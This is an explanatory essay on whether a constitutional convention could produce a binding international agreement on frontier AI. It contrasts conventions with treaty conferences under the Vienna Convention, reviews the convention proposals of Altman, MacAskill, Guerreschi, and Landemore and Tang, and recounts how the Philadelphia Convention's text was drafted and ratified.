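# Constitutional Conventions as a Model for a Binding International Agreement on Frontier AI

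## What is a constitutional convention, and how does it differ from a treaty conference?

A constitutional convention is a temporary body of delegates who meet to write or revise a constitution. It is separate from the ordinary legislature and does not govern. The delegates normally submit their text to others, most often the voters, to accept or reject. The best-known example is the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which wrote the Constitution of the United States. Chile, Iceland, Ireland and the Philippines have since held conventions of some kind.

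Sovereign states that want common rules, by contrast, send representatives to a treaty conference. The representatives agree on a text, and each government then decides whether to join. A binding international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would ordinarily be made this way. Whether a constitutional convention could produce one instead depends on a few legal differences between the two methods.

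The word "convention" can be confusing here because it is also a common title for a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that, as a title, it now generally means a formal treaty among a large number of states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which contains most of the rules discussed below, is a convention only in that sense. "Charter" is a more useful term because it means a founding text that creates institutions and sets rules they must obey. It therefore covers both a national constitution and a treaty that founds an international organisation, such as the Charter of the United Nations.

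### The five steps of a constitutional convention

A convention has five steps: the call, the selection of delegates, drafting, ratification and dissolution. The call must come from someone with the authority to make it. In New York, the voters decide. Under the state constitution, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Future constitutional conventions* (2014), they have been asked every twenty years since 1957, and the legislature may also ask them at other times. Illinois has a higher threshold, requiring approval from three-fifths of those voting on the question or a majority of everyone voting in the election. In the Philippines, Congress can call a convention by a vote of two-thirds of all its members, or refer the question to the electorate by a simple majority.

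Whoever calls a convention also sets its mandate, meaning its task and its limits. They usually do this through an enabling act, a law that sets out how voters will elect the delegates, what powers the delegates will have and how ratification will work. The limits can be very light. When the United States authorised Puerto Rico to write its own constitution in 1950, it required only a republican form of government and a bill of rights.

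Voters usually elect delegates to a constitutional convention for that one job. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, traces the practice to "conventions of the people" in Britain's North American colonies, where voters in towns and counties chose the delegates directly. The work is not left to the legislature because a constitution limits the legislature, and legislators who draft one are setting the limits on their own power. In Massachusetts, legislators made up the convention of 1778, but the constitution that the state adopted came from the convention of 1779–80, which was made up of specially elected delegates.

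That second Massachusetts convention shows the remaining steps. John Adams did most of the drafting. The convention published its proposal in early March 1780, and town meetings across the state debated whether to ratify it, which here means accepting the text as binding. On 15 June the convention approved a modified version, after a vote that caused some controversy. The next day it called elections for a governor and legislature under the new constitution, then adjourned for good. Dissolution matters because the delegates do not stay on to run the institutions they have designed.

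This process can take years. J. H. Snider's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* describes a convention now under way in the US Virgin Islands. The legislature agreed in 2020 to put the call for a convention on the ballot, voters elected delegates in 2024, and the vote on the finished text is due in 2027. Snider also argues that American state legislatures fiercely oppose calling conventions because a convention weakens their hold over constitutional change. For the same reason, governments might well oppose handing a subject like AI to a body they do not control.

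### How a treaty conference works

The conference that wrote the modern rules on treaties is a fair example of a treaty conference. On 5 December 1966, the United Nations General Assembly decided to convene a conference of plenipotentiaries, or representatives with authority to act for their governments. It met in Vienna in two sessions, in 1968 and 1969. The conference adopted the text on 22 May 1969 with 79 votes in favour, according to the American Society of International Law's *Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and the text was ready for signature the next day. It became binding only on 27 January 1980.

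Delegates to a treaty conference represent their states. A treaty on the representation of states defines a delegate as a person whom a state designates to take part "as its representative" (United Nations, 1975). UNITAR's *Manual for UN Delegates*, a handbook from the UN's training institute, is written for readers whose government has assigned them to represent it. Delegates prove their authority with credentials, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, describes as the document by which a state authorises a delegate to attend and, where necessary, to negotiate and adopt a text. If someone acts for a state without authority, the act has no legal effect under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention unless the state later confirms it.

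An elected delegate to a constitutional convention who is persuaded by an argument can vote accordingly, while a diplomat at a treaty conference acts under instructions and usually has to ask the ministry before changing position.

The United Nations does not control a treaty conference, even one it has called. According to the UN, such a conference is not a UN organ, exists independently, and has its own rules of procedure. The conference itself adopts the treaty.

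Adoption is the vote or consensus that fixes a treaty's wording before anyone is bound by it. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention has two default rules. Outside a conference, every state that took part in drawing up the treaty must agree to the wording. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. So if 150 states vote, 100 can adopt a text over the objections of the other 50. The majority decides only the wording, and any of the 150 states can still decline to join the treaty.

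Signature usually comes next. A signature alone binds the state if the treaty provides for it or the negotiators intended it. More often, the state signs subject to ratification and takes on a weaker obligation. Under Article 18, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

By ratifying a treaty, a state establishes internationally that it consents to be bound. Many countries require a parliamentary vote first, but other governments look for the formal instrument of ratification, which the state normally deposits with whoever keeps the treaty. Ratifying a constitution is a rather different event. The voters of Massachusetts made one decision for all of Massachusetts, whereas each state ratifying a treaty decides separately.

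The last step is entry into force, when a ratified text begins to bind those who accepted it. The drafters may set a ratification threshold, which is the number or kind of ratifications the treaty needs. If they set none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that negotiated the text, which would give each of them a veto. The clauses on ratification and entry into force apply from adoption, because otherwise no rule would govern how the rest enters into force. The Vienna Convention set its own threshold at 35 states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, and took more than ten years to reach it.

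A low threshold does not guarantee speed either. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). *Beyond a piecemeal approach* explains that a framework convention starts with loosely specified obligations, which later protocols fill in. The convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force at least three months after the fifth. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), but in October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the European Union. Even if four more had followed at once, the waiting period would have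 kept the convention out of force until 2027.

### Who has to obey the result

The main legal difference between a constitutional convention and a treaty conference is what happens to those who reject the result. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it "without its consent", and the state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Similarly, unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it. A treaty does bind the states that have joined it, and Article 26 requires them to perform it in good faith.

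There is one way around the consent rule, though it probably won't help much with AI. Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty as customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as obligatory. The basic rules of treaty law are an example. The United Nations describes them as the product of long practice among states and regards them as custom, so they apply well beyond the parties to the Vienna Convention. Frontier AI has no comparable history of state practice, and waiting for one to develop would largely defeat the purpose.

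Unlike a treaty, a constitution can bind communities that reject it. A Massachusetts town that voted against the state's 1780 constitution still had to live under it, because the town already belonged to a political community that could decide for all its members.

| Question | Constitutional convention | Treaty conference |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the delegates? | Usually the voters, by election | Governments, by appointment |
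| Do the delegates act on instructions? | Usually not, though the mandate may limit their subject | Yes |
| Who ratifies? | Usually the voters, in one collective decision | Each state, for itself |
| Whom does the text bind? | Everyone in the territory | The states that consent to it |
| Can it bind a dissenter? | Yes, once the required majority has accepted it | No, unless the rule becomes custom |

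The 1787 constitutional convention also resembled a treaty conference, because separate states sent the delegates and the new Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. This resemblance is a large part of its appeal as a precedent for an agreement between countries.

The power over dissenters in the table's bottom row comes from the community that called the convention and agreed, in advance or by long habit, to abide by the result. The convention itself doesn't supply it, since elected delegates with free votes have no more authority over an unwilling outsider than diplomats do. Countries could copy the first two rows of the table now. The last two are much harder to copy because Massachusetts already had an electorate and a legislature, and no world equivalent of either exists.

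### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Training frontier AI systems takes enormous computing power, and the expense keeps the number of serious competitors small. Most of the leaders, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. The United States and China can regulate these companies directly, so an agreement without both of them would not cover most frontier development, however many other states joined. As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits that development. The Council of Europe calls its AI convention the first legally binding international treaty in the field, but the convention would not fill this gap even if it were in force. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use,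 except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would mostly cover a company training a new model in its own data centre. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China is listed neither among the states that helped draft it nor among the signatories.

*Beyond a piecemeal approach* observes that very few proposals for governing AI internationally have discussed treaty models or design. Anyone who wants to use a convention for this purpose must answer at least three design questions. The first is who would choose the delegates, and whether they would be free to vote as they think best or would speak for their governments. The second is how many ratifications the text needs to take effect, and whether it can do so without the United States or China. The third is whether the charter could really bind the states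 that wrote and accepted it, and what, if anything, it could require of a state that refused.

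## Who has proposed a convention for AI, and what would it do?

The idea of a constitutional convention for AI dates back to at least 2016, when Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, turned to James Madison's notes on the Philadelphia Convention in search of a democratic way to introduce AI to the world, according to the historian Jill Lepore's New York Times essay *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. Other people have since developed more detailed plans, but they disagree about who should send the delegates, whether to start without the United States and China, and how binding the result should be.

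### Altman's convention

Altman returned to the subject in 2023, in an ABC interview that The New Atlantis quotes. He imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a "governing document" for language model developers. He went further in the 25 March episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023). His "platonic ideal" was a thoughtful conversation among everyone on earth about where to draw the limits on AI, with "something like the US Constitutional Convention" to debate them. The participants would agree on overall rules that gave nobody everything they wanted, and OpenAI and other developers would build those rules into their systems. Countries could set their own versions within the common limits, for example on free speech, and users could adjust the system further within their country's rules.

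This convention would have a narrower scope than the comparison with 1787 suggests. Altman was talking about what an AI system may do for its users, not how powerful a system a company may train or when it would have to stop. The rules would take effect when developers adopted them, without ratification by any state.

Altman conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the process was "impractical as stated" and said he was looking for something close to it. He also rejected giving the job to the United Nations and accepting whatever it decided. He said that OpenAI would have to fix the system if it broke, and that OpenAI knew more than other people about what was coming. Those are good reasons for a convention to hear from developers, but they don't justify letting developers write the agreement, because developers would have the same conflict of interest as legislators who draft a constitution.

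The essay in The New Atlantis objects instead that people can't deliberate well about a technology they haven't seen. It asks the reader to imagine that Thomas Newcomen, after installing his steam engine at a coal mine in 1712, had invited Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a sample of peasants to decide how the world should use it. They could hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution, let alone agreed on what they wanted from it. This is a strong argument against a convention that writes detailed permanent rules, but a weaker one against a charter that creates an institution and lets it revise the rules as the technology changes. The essay also objects that deliberation is slow, which is harder to answer.

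As Lepore observes, neither the governance board nor an AI convention ever came about. Her claim that the public never helped to draft a constitution for an AI system is slightly too strong. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and tested a model on them, according to the political theorist Hélène Landemore (*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). OpenAI funded ten teams that year to test ways of gathering public input. But a "constitution" in this sense is a list of principles for a model's behaviour, and the company decides whether to use it. A small team at Anthropic wrote the version published in January 2026, with input from a few outside experts and from the model itself.

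Lepore suggests that Americans revive their neglected conventions and amendments to deal with AI. That could bind American companies, but not companies in other countries.

### MacAskill's one-month convention

The philosopher William MacAskill wants to hold a convention at a particular moment. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, is concerned with an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, a list from the research organisation that published the plan, dates it to 26 January 2026. MacAskill calls it work in progress and does not currently intend to pursue it further. It has four steps:

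1. Experts define a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. Technical benchmarks, AI investment and macroeconomic indicators serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts decides whether AI has crossed it.
2. The United States promises in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month when that happens.
3. During the month, the United States hosts a convention. Other countries may send delegates if they verifiably pause too and refrain from aggressive acts, such as stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).
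4. The convention drafts a series of treaties on matters that have little or no regulation.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that the others can no longer threaten it. He also wants it late enough that politicians can see what is coming and that AI can help the delegates think. A fixed threshold would give people an event to organise around, which is easier than organising around a gradual process.

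The convention's mandate would cover limits on AI development and on who may have superintelligence, as well as new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill prefers to bundle these subjects because they'll arrive at about the same time and affect one another. The delegates' powers would be much narrower than this mandate. Other countries would provide "input", and the United States would probably make the final decisions. His precedent is the UN Charter, which he describes as almost wholly an American text.

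Legally, this would be a treaty conference between governments. MacAskill gives no ratification threshold. If experts did most of the drafting beforehand, as he expects, a month might be enough to adopt a text, but legislatures would almost certainly need longer to ratify it. Companies would then resume work before anything bound them, unless the convention extended the pause, which he allows for.

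MacAskill raises most of the obvious objections himself. One is that the United States, if it leads in AI, could gain all the power by continuing development and so has little reason to pause. He replies that a pause would reduce the risk that other countries steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first. He also expects political leaders to feel uneasy about an upheaval that might remove them from power, and he doesn't think they act purely on narrow national interest.

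The evidence since then is mixed. In September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Yet *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Trump's refusal to slow down now does not rule out a one-month pause in an emergency, but MacAskill's proposal requires a promise to pause in advance.

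Another objection is that if the United States soon has overwhelming power, nobody could make it keep its promises. MacAskill answers that it might keep them anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a requirement that further AI development take place in an international collaboration. The second answer is much better, because other countries would gain access to the technology while they still had some leverage. A companion series by Forethought describes such a project. The United States would run it day to day, and other members would influence only a small number of decisions.

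The plan also depends on how fast AI advances. If AI goes from the threshold to superintelligence in days, the delegates will arrive too late, and if it takes many years, ordinary politics could probably cope. MacAskill's best guess is an acceleration over some months or a few years, and he thinks the very fast case is unlikely. He also assumes that the leading country is more than a month ahead, because otherwise it could lose its lead during even a short pause.

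He considers immediate regulation the most compelling alternative, but prefers to wait, mainly because governments will understand more later and have better AI to advise them. However, waiting depends heavily on the expert panel. Its members would have to announce, on disputed evidence, that the country's most valuable companies must stop work. Those companies would have strong reasons to argue that the threshold had not yet been reached.

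### Guerreschi's constituent assembly

Rufo Guerreschi, a campaigner based in Rome, proposed starting the process without the United States. His model is the Annapolis meeting of 1786, at which delegates from five American states called for what became the Philadelphia Convention. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, written ahead of a summit planned for June 2024, Guerreschi and Savio suggest that as few as seven diverse states could begin. These states would attract dozens more, agree on a mandate and election rules, and convene an assembly to write a charter. The charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. Guerreschi and Savio do not say whether it would also bind the states that had not.

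Guerreschi's campaign, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, proposed that citizens directly elect 20% of the delegates and that a lottery choose another 5%, which presumably leaves the rest to governments. Population and GDP would largely determine the weight of each vote. The assembly's mandate would be to design an organisation with three agencies. One would set safety standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI, another would run a public-private laboratory costing at least $15 billion, and the third would certify secure computer systems for governments to rely on.

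The initiative argues for a convention on the grounds that ordinary treaty-making has failed. It blames unanimity and unstructured summits for weak results on climate change and nuclear disarmament, and argues that majority voting on a single text would do better. Guerreschi and Savio think small and medium-sized states have a particular reason to join, because none of them can do much about AI alone.

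The problem with starting an assembly with seven willing states is that most of the companies worth regulating are based elsewhere. Guerreschi and Savio reply that the members would still gain bargaining power over the superpowers in trade and safety regulation, and that other states could join later. Under the initiative's rules, the United States or China could join at any time, but its participation would be suspended until the other joined too. The advantage is that neither country would have to accept limits while its rival stayed free of them. But as long as either stays out, the charter's ban on dangerous AI would be worldwide in principle but not in practice.

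The campaign's own reports suggest that it won little support from governments. In March 2024 it met with the United Nations missions of four African and South American states, which it did not name and which together had 120 million people. It moved its first summit from June to November of that year. Guerreschi (2025) then relaunched the idea under a new name in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*. The original Baruch Plan was the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international agency. Guerreschi kept the assembly modelled on the 1787 convention, but promised China, the United States and other powerful states a larger say in it. He also warned against leaving the treaty to Washington and Beijing, arguing that other countries would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in writing.

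The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has since moved a long way towards the course he warned against. It reported a "major strategic pivot" in late 2025, from approaching many states to persuading the people who influence Trump's AI policy. In its current funding appeal, the coalition calls for a binding treaty led by the United States and China, describes Trump as "the bottleneck", and does not mention an assembly. It says it has working channels to four of the twelve power brokers it has identified, and it held a first round table in Washington in September 2026. It has ten member NGOs, one full-time director and costs of about $7,500 a month. It has raised $70,000 in total and lists no government among its supporters.

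### Landemore and Tang's citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, who teaches at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly to do the drafting, with no role for governments. A citizens' assembly is a body of ordinary people who study a question and then decide or recommend. Organisers usually choose the members by sortition, a lottery adjusted to mirror the population. Landemore and Tang made a similar case with a colleague three years earlier in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

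The newer argument, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), starts from 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and Altman agreed within hours. But no company wants to slow down alone, and neither does the American or the Chinese government. The race between companies and the race between countries also intensify each other, because American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win.

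Landemore and Tang think the competition over frontier AI is a stag hunt, though many people would call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. In Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Everybody prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. Here the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

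Some made-up numbers show why the distinction matters. Each cell gives the payoff to one country, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **The country races** | 2 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2, so it should slow down whenever *p* is above two-thirds. An inspection system that raised the country's confidence from 50% to 90% would change its decision without any threat or punishment. Now suppose that racing against a rival that has slowed down is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance can't solve it, because the country would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would keep its word.

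So the argument depends on how governments value winning. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the country in front. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he would value the lead more, which would put the 4 in the table. A government is in a stag hunt only if it takes the danger seriously.

Reassurance also has to be very strong when many companies are involved. If seven companies must all hold back and each is 90% likely to do so, the chance that any one company's six rivals all hold back is only 53%. With the payoffs above, that company should race.

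Landemore and Tang say assurance needs verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which is a start on verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival has little reason to trust the evaluators. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly independent of both companies and governments.

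Landemore had published a design for a three-tier global process the month before. The first tier is a consultation through the AI products that already reach hundreds of millions of people, which could produce a draft within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. The third and slowest tier would begin with local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, and lead to a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. She regards the United Nations as the natural body to convene it.

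She admits that the users of AI products are not a fair sample of humanity, and that AI models tend to narrow the range of the world's moral views when they summarise them. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them. That is true, but the correction often took more than a century. The slower tiers are the better safeguard if there is time for them.

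Landemore acknowledges that her AI constitution would bind states only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Governments and campaigners invoke that declaration, but no court can enforce it. She expects states that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. This would worry Europe more than the United States, where the leading designers of AI chips are based. Citizens could bear witness to the agreement but couldn't verify compliance, because their assembly can't look inside a Chinese or American data centre unless the government there lets its inspectors in. In China, the organisers would probably need official permission even to hold the lottery.

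The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, announced in March 2026 that a coalition had gathered in New Orleans "to ratify" a declaration of 33 principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as far apart as Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. It is fairly impressive that they agreed on a text that includes criminal liability for executives in some cases. But the declaration binds nobody, and its supporters had no authority to ratify it on behalf of anyone else.

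Among the proposals below, only Guerreschi's sets a ratification threshold.

| Proposal | Delegates | Mandate | Ratification | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | In the ideal version, everyone; on ABC, governments and international institutions | Rules for what AI systems may do | None by states | Developers build the rules into their systems |
| MacAskill, 2026 | States that verifiably pause, with the United States probably deciding | Treaties on AI and on the other effects of an intelligence explosion | No threshold given | That of a treaty, on the states that join |
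| Guerreschi, 2024 version | 20% elected and 5% chosen by lot, the rest presumably from governments | A charter for an organisation to regulate and develop AI | 65% of participating states | Binding once the threshold is met, with the position of non-ratifiers unclear |
| Landemore and Tang, 2026 | Ordinary citizens, independent of companies and governments | The pace of frontier AI and principles for its use | By the global assembly itself, in Landemore's design | Moral and political, like the Universal Declaration |
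| New Orleans declaration, 2026 | Campaign groups, unions, faith groups and others | 33 principles | By the coalition that wrote it | None |

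## How did the Philadelphia Convention make its text binding?

Altman and Guerreschi both borrowed from the Philadelphia Convention of 1787. The convention could not bind anyone. Its delegates wrote a text and a rule for bringing it into force, and the thirteen states took almost three years to finish deciding whether to accept it. The states already had a charter, but its amendment rule was so strict that the delegates bypassed it. Lawyers still disagree about whether bypassing the rule was legal.

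### One state could block any change

The existing charter was the Articles of Confederation, under which the states sent delegates to a Congress where each state had one vote. Article XIII made the union perpetual and allowed no alteration unless Congress agreed and every state legislature then confirmed it (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, University of Wisconsin, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024). The Articles themselves had taken more than three years to win unanimous acceptance. Congress sent them to the states in November 1777, and Maryland, the last to accept them, did so in February 1781, according to the historian John Kaminski in the Heritage Foundation's *The Ratification Clause*.

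That same month, Congress asked for the power to levy an impost, a 5% duty on imports, to pay off the debt from the war with Britain. Rhode Island alone refused, in November 1782, which was enough to defeat it. CSAC's *Introduction to Ratification in Rhode Island* (2023) explains that some Rhode Islanders feared the revenue would make Congress independent of the states. Others did not want speculators who had bought federal debt cheaply to collect its full value. Congress proposed a second impost in 1783. Rhode Island eventually agreed, but in May 1786 New York attached conditions that Congress would not accept. No amendment to the Articles ever won the consent of all thirteen legislatures.

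Virginia then tried a meeting outside Congress. In January 1786 its legislature appointed commissioners to discuss trade with the other states, and twelve men from five states met at Annapolis, Maryland, that September. Four more states had appointed commissioners who did not attend, including Rhode Island, whose commissioners were still traveling when the meeting ended.

The twelve commissioners decided they were too few to deal with trade, and instead called for a second convention to meet in Philadelphia in May 1787 and consider whatever changes the federal government needed. Only New Jersey had authorised its commissioners to look beyond commerce, and the twelve conceded in their report, published in CSAC's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024), that they might "seem to exceed the strict bounds of their appointment". Guerreschi wanted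 seven states to follow this precedent. It is a good precedent for a few states issuing an invitation, which was all the Annapolis meeting did. The report kept the unanimity rule, so the new convention's proposals would still have needed approval from Congress and every state legislature.

### What the states told their delegates to do

Six states chose delegates before Congress had acted, according to Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention*. Others wanted Congress to authorise the convention first and set some limits on it. On 21 February 1787 Congress resolved that it was "expedient" for a convention to meet in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". The convention would report its proposals to Congress and the state legislatures, and they would take effect once Congress agreed to them and the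 states confirmed them. But the preamble, also printed in CSAC's *Confederation Congress Calls the Constitutional Convention, 21 February 1787* (2024), describes a convention as the most likely way to establish "a firm national government". Delegates could therefore cite the text in support of either amending the Articles or replacing them.

The states' instructions to their delegates varied. Connecticut's legislature recited the "sole & express Purpose" formula when it appointed its delegates, as CSAC's *Connecticut, 17 May 1787* (2024) shows. Delaware's act of 3 February, reproduced in CSAC's *Delaware, 3 February 1787* (2024), told its delegates to discuss whatever alterations and further provisions the union needed, but forbade them to change the rule that each state had one vote in Congress. According to Concordia University Irvine's *Monday, May 21, 1787*, George Read, one of the delegates,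 was largely responsible for that restriction and wanted it to protect the small states.

### The convention and its bargains

The convention sat from 25 May to 17 September 1787. Fifty-five men attended, from every state except Rhode Island, whose legislature voted three times that year against sending anyone. State legislatures chose the delegates, who met in secret and voted by state, as the legal historian Gerard Magliocca notes in *Article V Constitutional Conventions*. In these respects the meeting resembled a treaty conference much more than it did the elected Massachusetts convention of 1779–80. Magliocca thinks its legitimacy with the public depended heavily on two delegates, George Washington and Benjamin Franklin. An AI convention would struggle to find anyone whom Americans, Chinese and Europeans all trusted that much.

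Some delegates doubted their authority almost at once. On 30 May, according to Madison's notes, Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina questioned whether Congress's resolution or the delegates' commissions allowed them to discuss a system built on different principles from the Articles. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts seemed to share the doubt, but the delegates continued.

The hardest bargain concerned representation. The large states wanted seats in proportion to population, and the small states wanted to keep one vote each. The delegates settled on two chambers, with a House of Representatives based on population and a Senate in which every state had the same number of votes. They made the Senate arrangement very hard to undo by providing in Article V, the amendment clause, that no state can lose its equal vote there without its consent (quoted in GPO's *Mode of Amendment*, 2017).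 Delaware's legislature had told its delegates to protect the state's equal vote, which it kept only in the Senate.

The delegates also bargained over slavery. They counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting House seats, a ratio Congress had proposed in 1783 for dividing federal expenses among the states. They also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V prohibited amending that clause until then. Enslaved people had no delegate at the convention and no vote on the result. A convention of states can reach agreement by accepting terms that harm people whom no delegate represents, and this could happen in negotiations over AI too.

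### Article VII

The delegates argued about ratification from the first week. The Virginia Plan, which opened the debate on 29 May, proposed that Congress approve the text and that specially elected conventions in each state then ratify it. Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected that the Articles already had an amendment procedure. Most of the replies in Kaminski's account were practical. Rufus King of Massachusetts pointed out that a convention was a single body, whereas most state legislatures had two chambers, either of which could reject the text. Legislators would also hesitate to approve a constitution that reduced their own powers. Pierce Butler of South Carolina added that legislators had sworn oaths to support their state governments.

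James Madison of Virginia had a more principled reason for preferring conventions. The new text would encroach on the state constitutions, and if state legislatures ratified it, they would be claiming the power to change the constitutions that had created them. Another Heritage Foundation essay, *Ratification Clause*, quotes him calling this "a novel and dangerous doctrine". The people could change those constitutions, and in this theory an elected convention acted for the people. On 23 July the delegates voted, nine states to one, to have state conventions ratify the text.

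At the end of August the delegates debated how many states would have to ratify. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed seven, a bare majority, and then suggested eight. Sherman wanted at least ten. King and Daniel Carroll of Maryland wanted all thirteen, because otherwise the Constitution would apply to states that had not accepted it. Edmund Randolph of Virginia favoured nine, partly because people were used to that number from the Articles, which required nine states to declare war, borrow money or ratify a treaty.

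King dealt with his own objection the next day. He moved that the Constitution should take effect only among the states that ratified it, and the convention agreed by nine votes to one. After that, only Maryland still voted to require ratification by all thirteen. A proposal to require ten states failed by seven votes to four, and one to require nine passed by eight to three.

The delegates then removed the requirement that Congress approve the text, again by eight to three. Thomas FitzSimons of Pennsylvania later explained that this would spare Congress from an act inconsistent with the Articles, the source of its authority. Gerry complained that they were annulling the confederation with very little ceremony. On 10 September Alexander Hamilton of New York tried to restore the requirement, and lost by ten votes to one.

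Article VII is a single sentence that made ratification by nine state conventions sufficient to establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same". It therefore bound only the states that ratified. If nine accepted and four refused, the nine would form a new government with no authority over the other four.

A modern treaty usually works the same way, so a group of countries could copy Article VII into an AI charter without legal trouble. Countries have not promised one another to regulate AI only by unanimous consent. The delegates of 1787 had a legal problem because their states had promised to change their union only if every state agreed.

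### How the states ratified

Congress took up the Constitution on 26 September 1787. Two of its members, Nathan Dane of Massachusetts and Richard Henry Lee of Virginia, wanted to tell the states that the convention had violated both the Articles and the February resolution. The Constitution's supporters, who called themselves Federalists, had a large majority but wanted to avoid any appearance of opposition, so they agreed to forward the text without approving it. In return, Congress struck all signs of the debate from its journal. The resolution of 28 September began "Resolved Unanimously", although Congress had agreed unanimously only on sending the text to the states. Washington wrote to Madison that "this apparent unanimity will have its effect".

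The table uses CSAC's dates. The votes come from Teaching American History's *Dates of Ratification of the Constitution* and, from Virginia onwards, concon.info's *Ratification of the U.S. Constitution*.

| State | Ratified | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 7 December 1787 | 30–0 |
| Pennsylvania | 12 December 1787 | 46–23 |
| New Jersey | 18 December 1787 | 38–0 |
| Georgia | 31 December 1787 | 26–0 |
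| Connecticut | 9 January 1788 | 128–40 |
| Massachusetts | 6 February 1788 | 187–168 |
| Maryland | 26 April 1788 | 63–11 |
| South Carolina | 23 May 1788 | 149–73 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June 1788 | 57–47 |
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89–79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30–27 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194–77 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34–32 |

Ratification was closer than the totals make it look. Massachusetts would have voted no if ten delegates had changed sides, Virginia if six had, and New York if two had. New Hampshire's ratification, the ninth, met the threshold in Article VII, but a union without Virginia and New York would have been weak.

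Moderate Federalists in Massachusetts found a way to get the Constitution ratified. They proposed ratifying the text as it stood while recommending amendments, which won over enough opponents, or Anti-Federalists, to pass it. Massachusetts recommended nine amendments, and every later state except Maryland also proposed some, according to the encyclopedia entry *Constitution, Ratification of*. In New Hampshire, the Federalists first had to accept a four-month adjournment to avoid defeat.

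It mattered whether states recommended amendments or demanded them, because if each state had made its acceptance conditional on its own changes, no two would have ratified quite the same text. Teaching American History's *Timeline of the Ratification of the Constitution* records that New York's convention considered conditional ratification and rejected it on 25 July 1788. The convention ratified the next day with 31 proposed amendments.

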